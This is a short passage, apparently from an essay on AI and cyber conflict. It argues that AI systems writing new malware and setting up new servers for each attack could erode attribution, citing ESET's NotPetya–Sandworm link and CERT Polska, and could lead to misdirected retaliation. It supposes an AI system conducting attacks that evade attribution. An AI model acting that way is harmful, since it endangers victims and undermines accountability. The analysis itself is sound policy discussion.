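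Attribution could also become harder. ESET tied NotPetya to Sandworm partly through similar code, and CERT Polska relied on servers and routers that the attackers had used before. An AI system that wrote new malware and set up new servers for every attack would leave fewer such links. Victims would then have more trouble justifying force, and there would be a greater risk of a frightened government using it against the wrong country.
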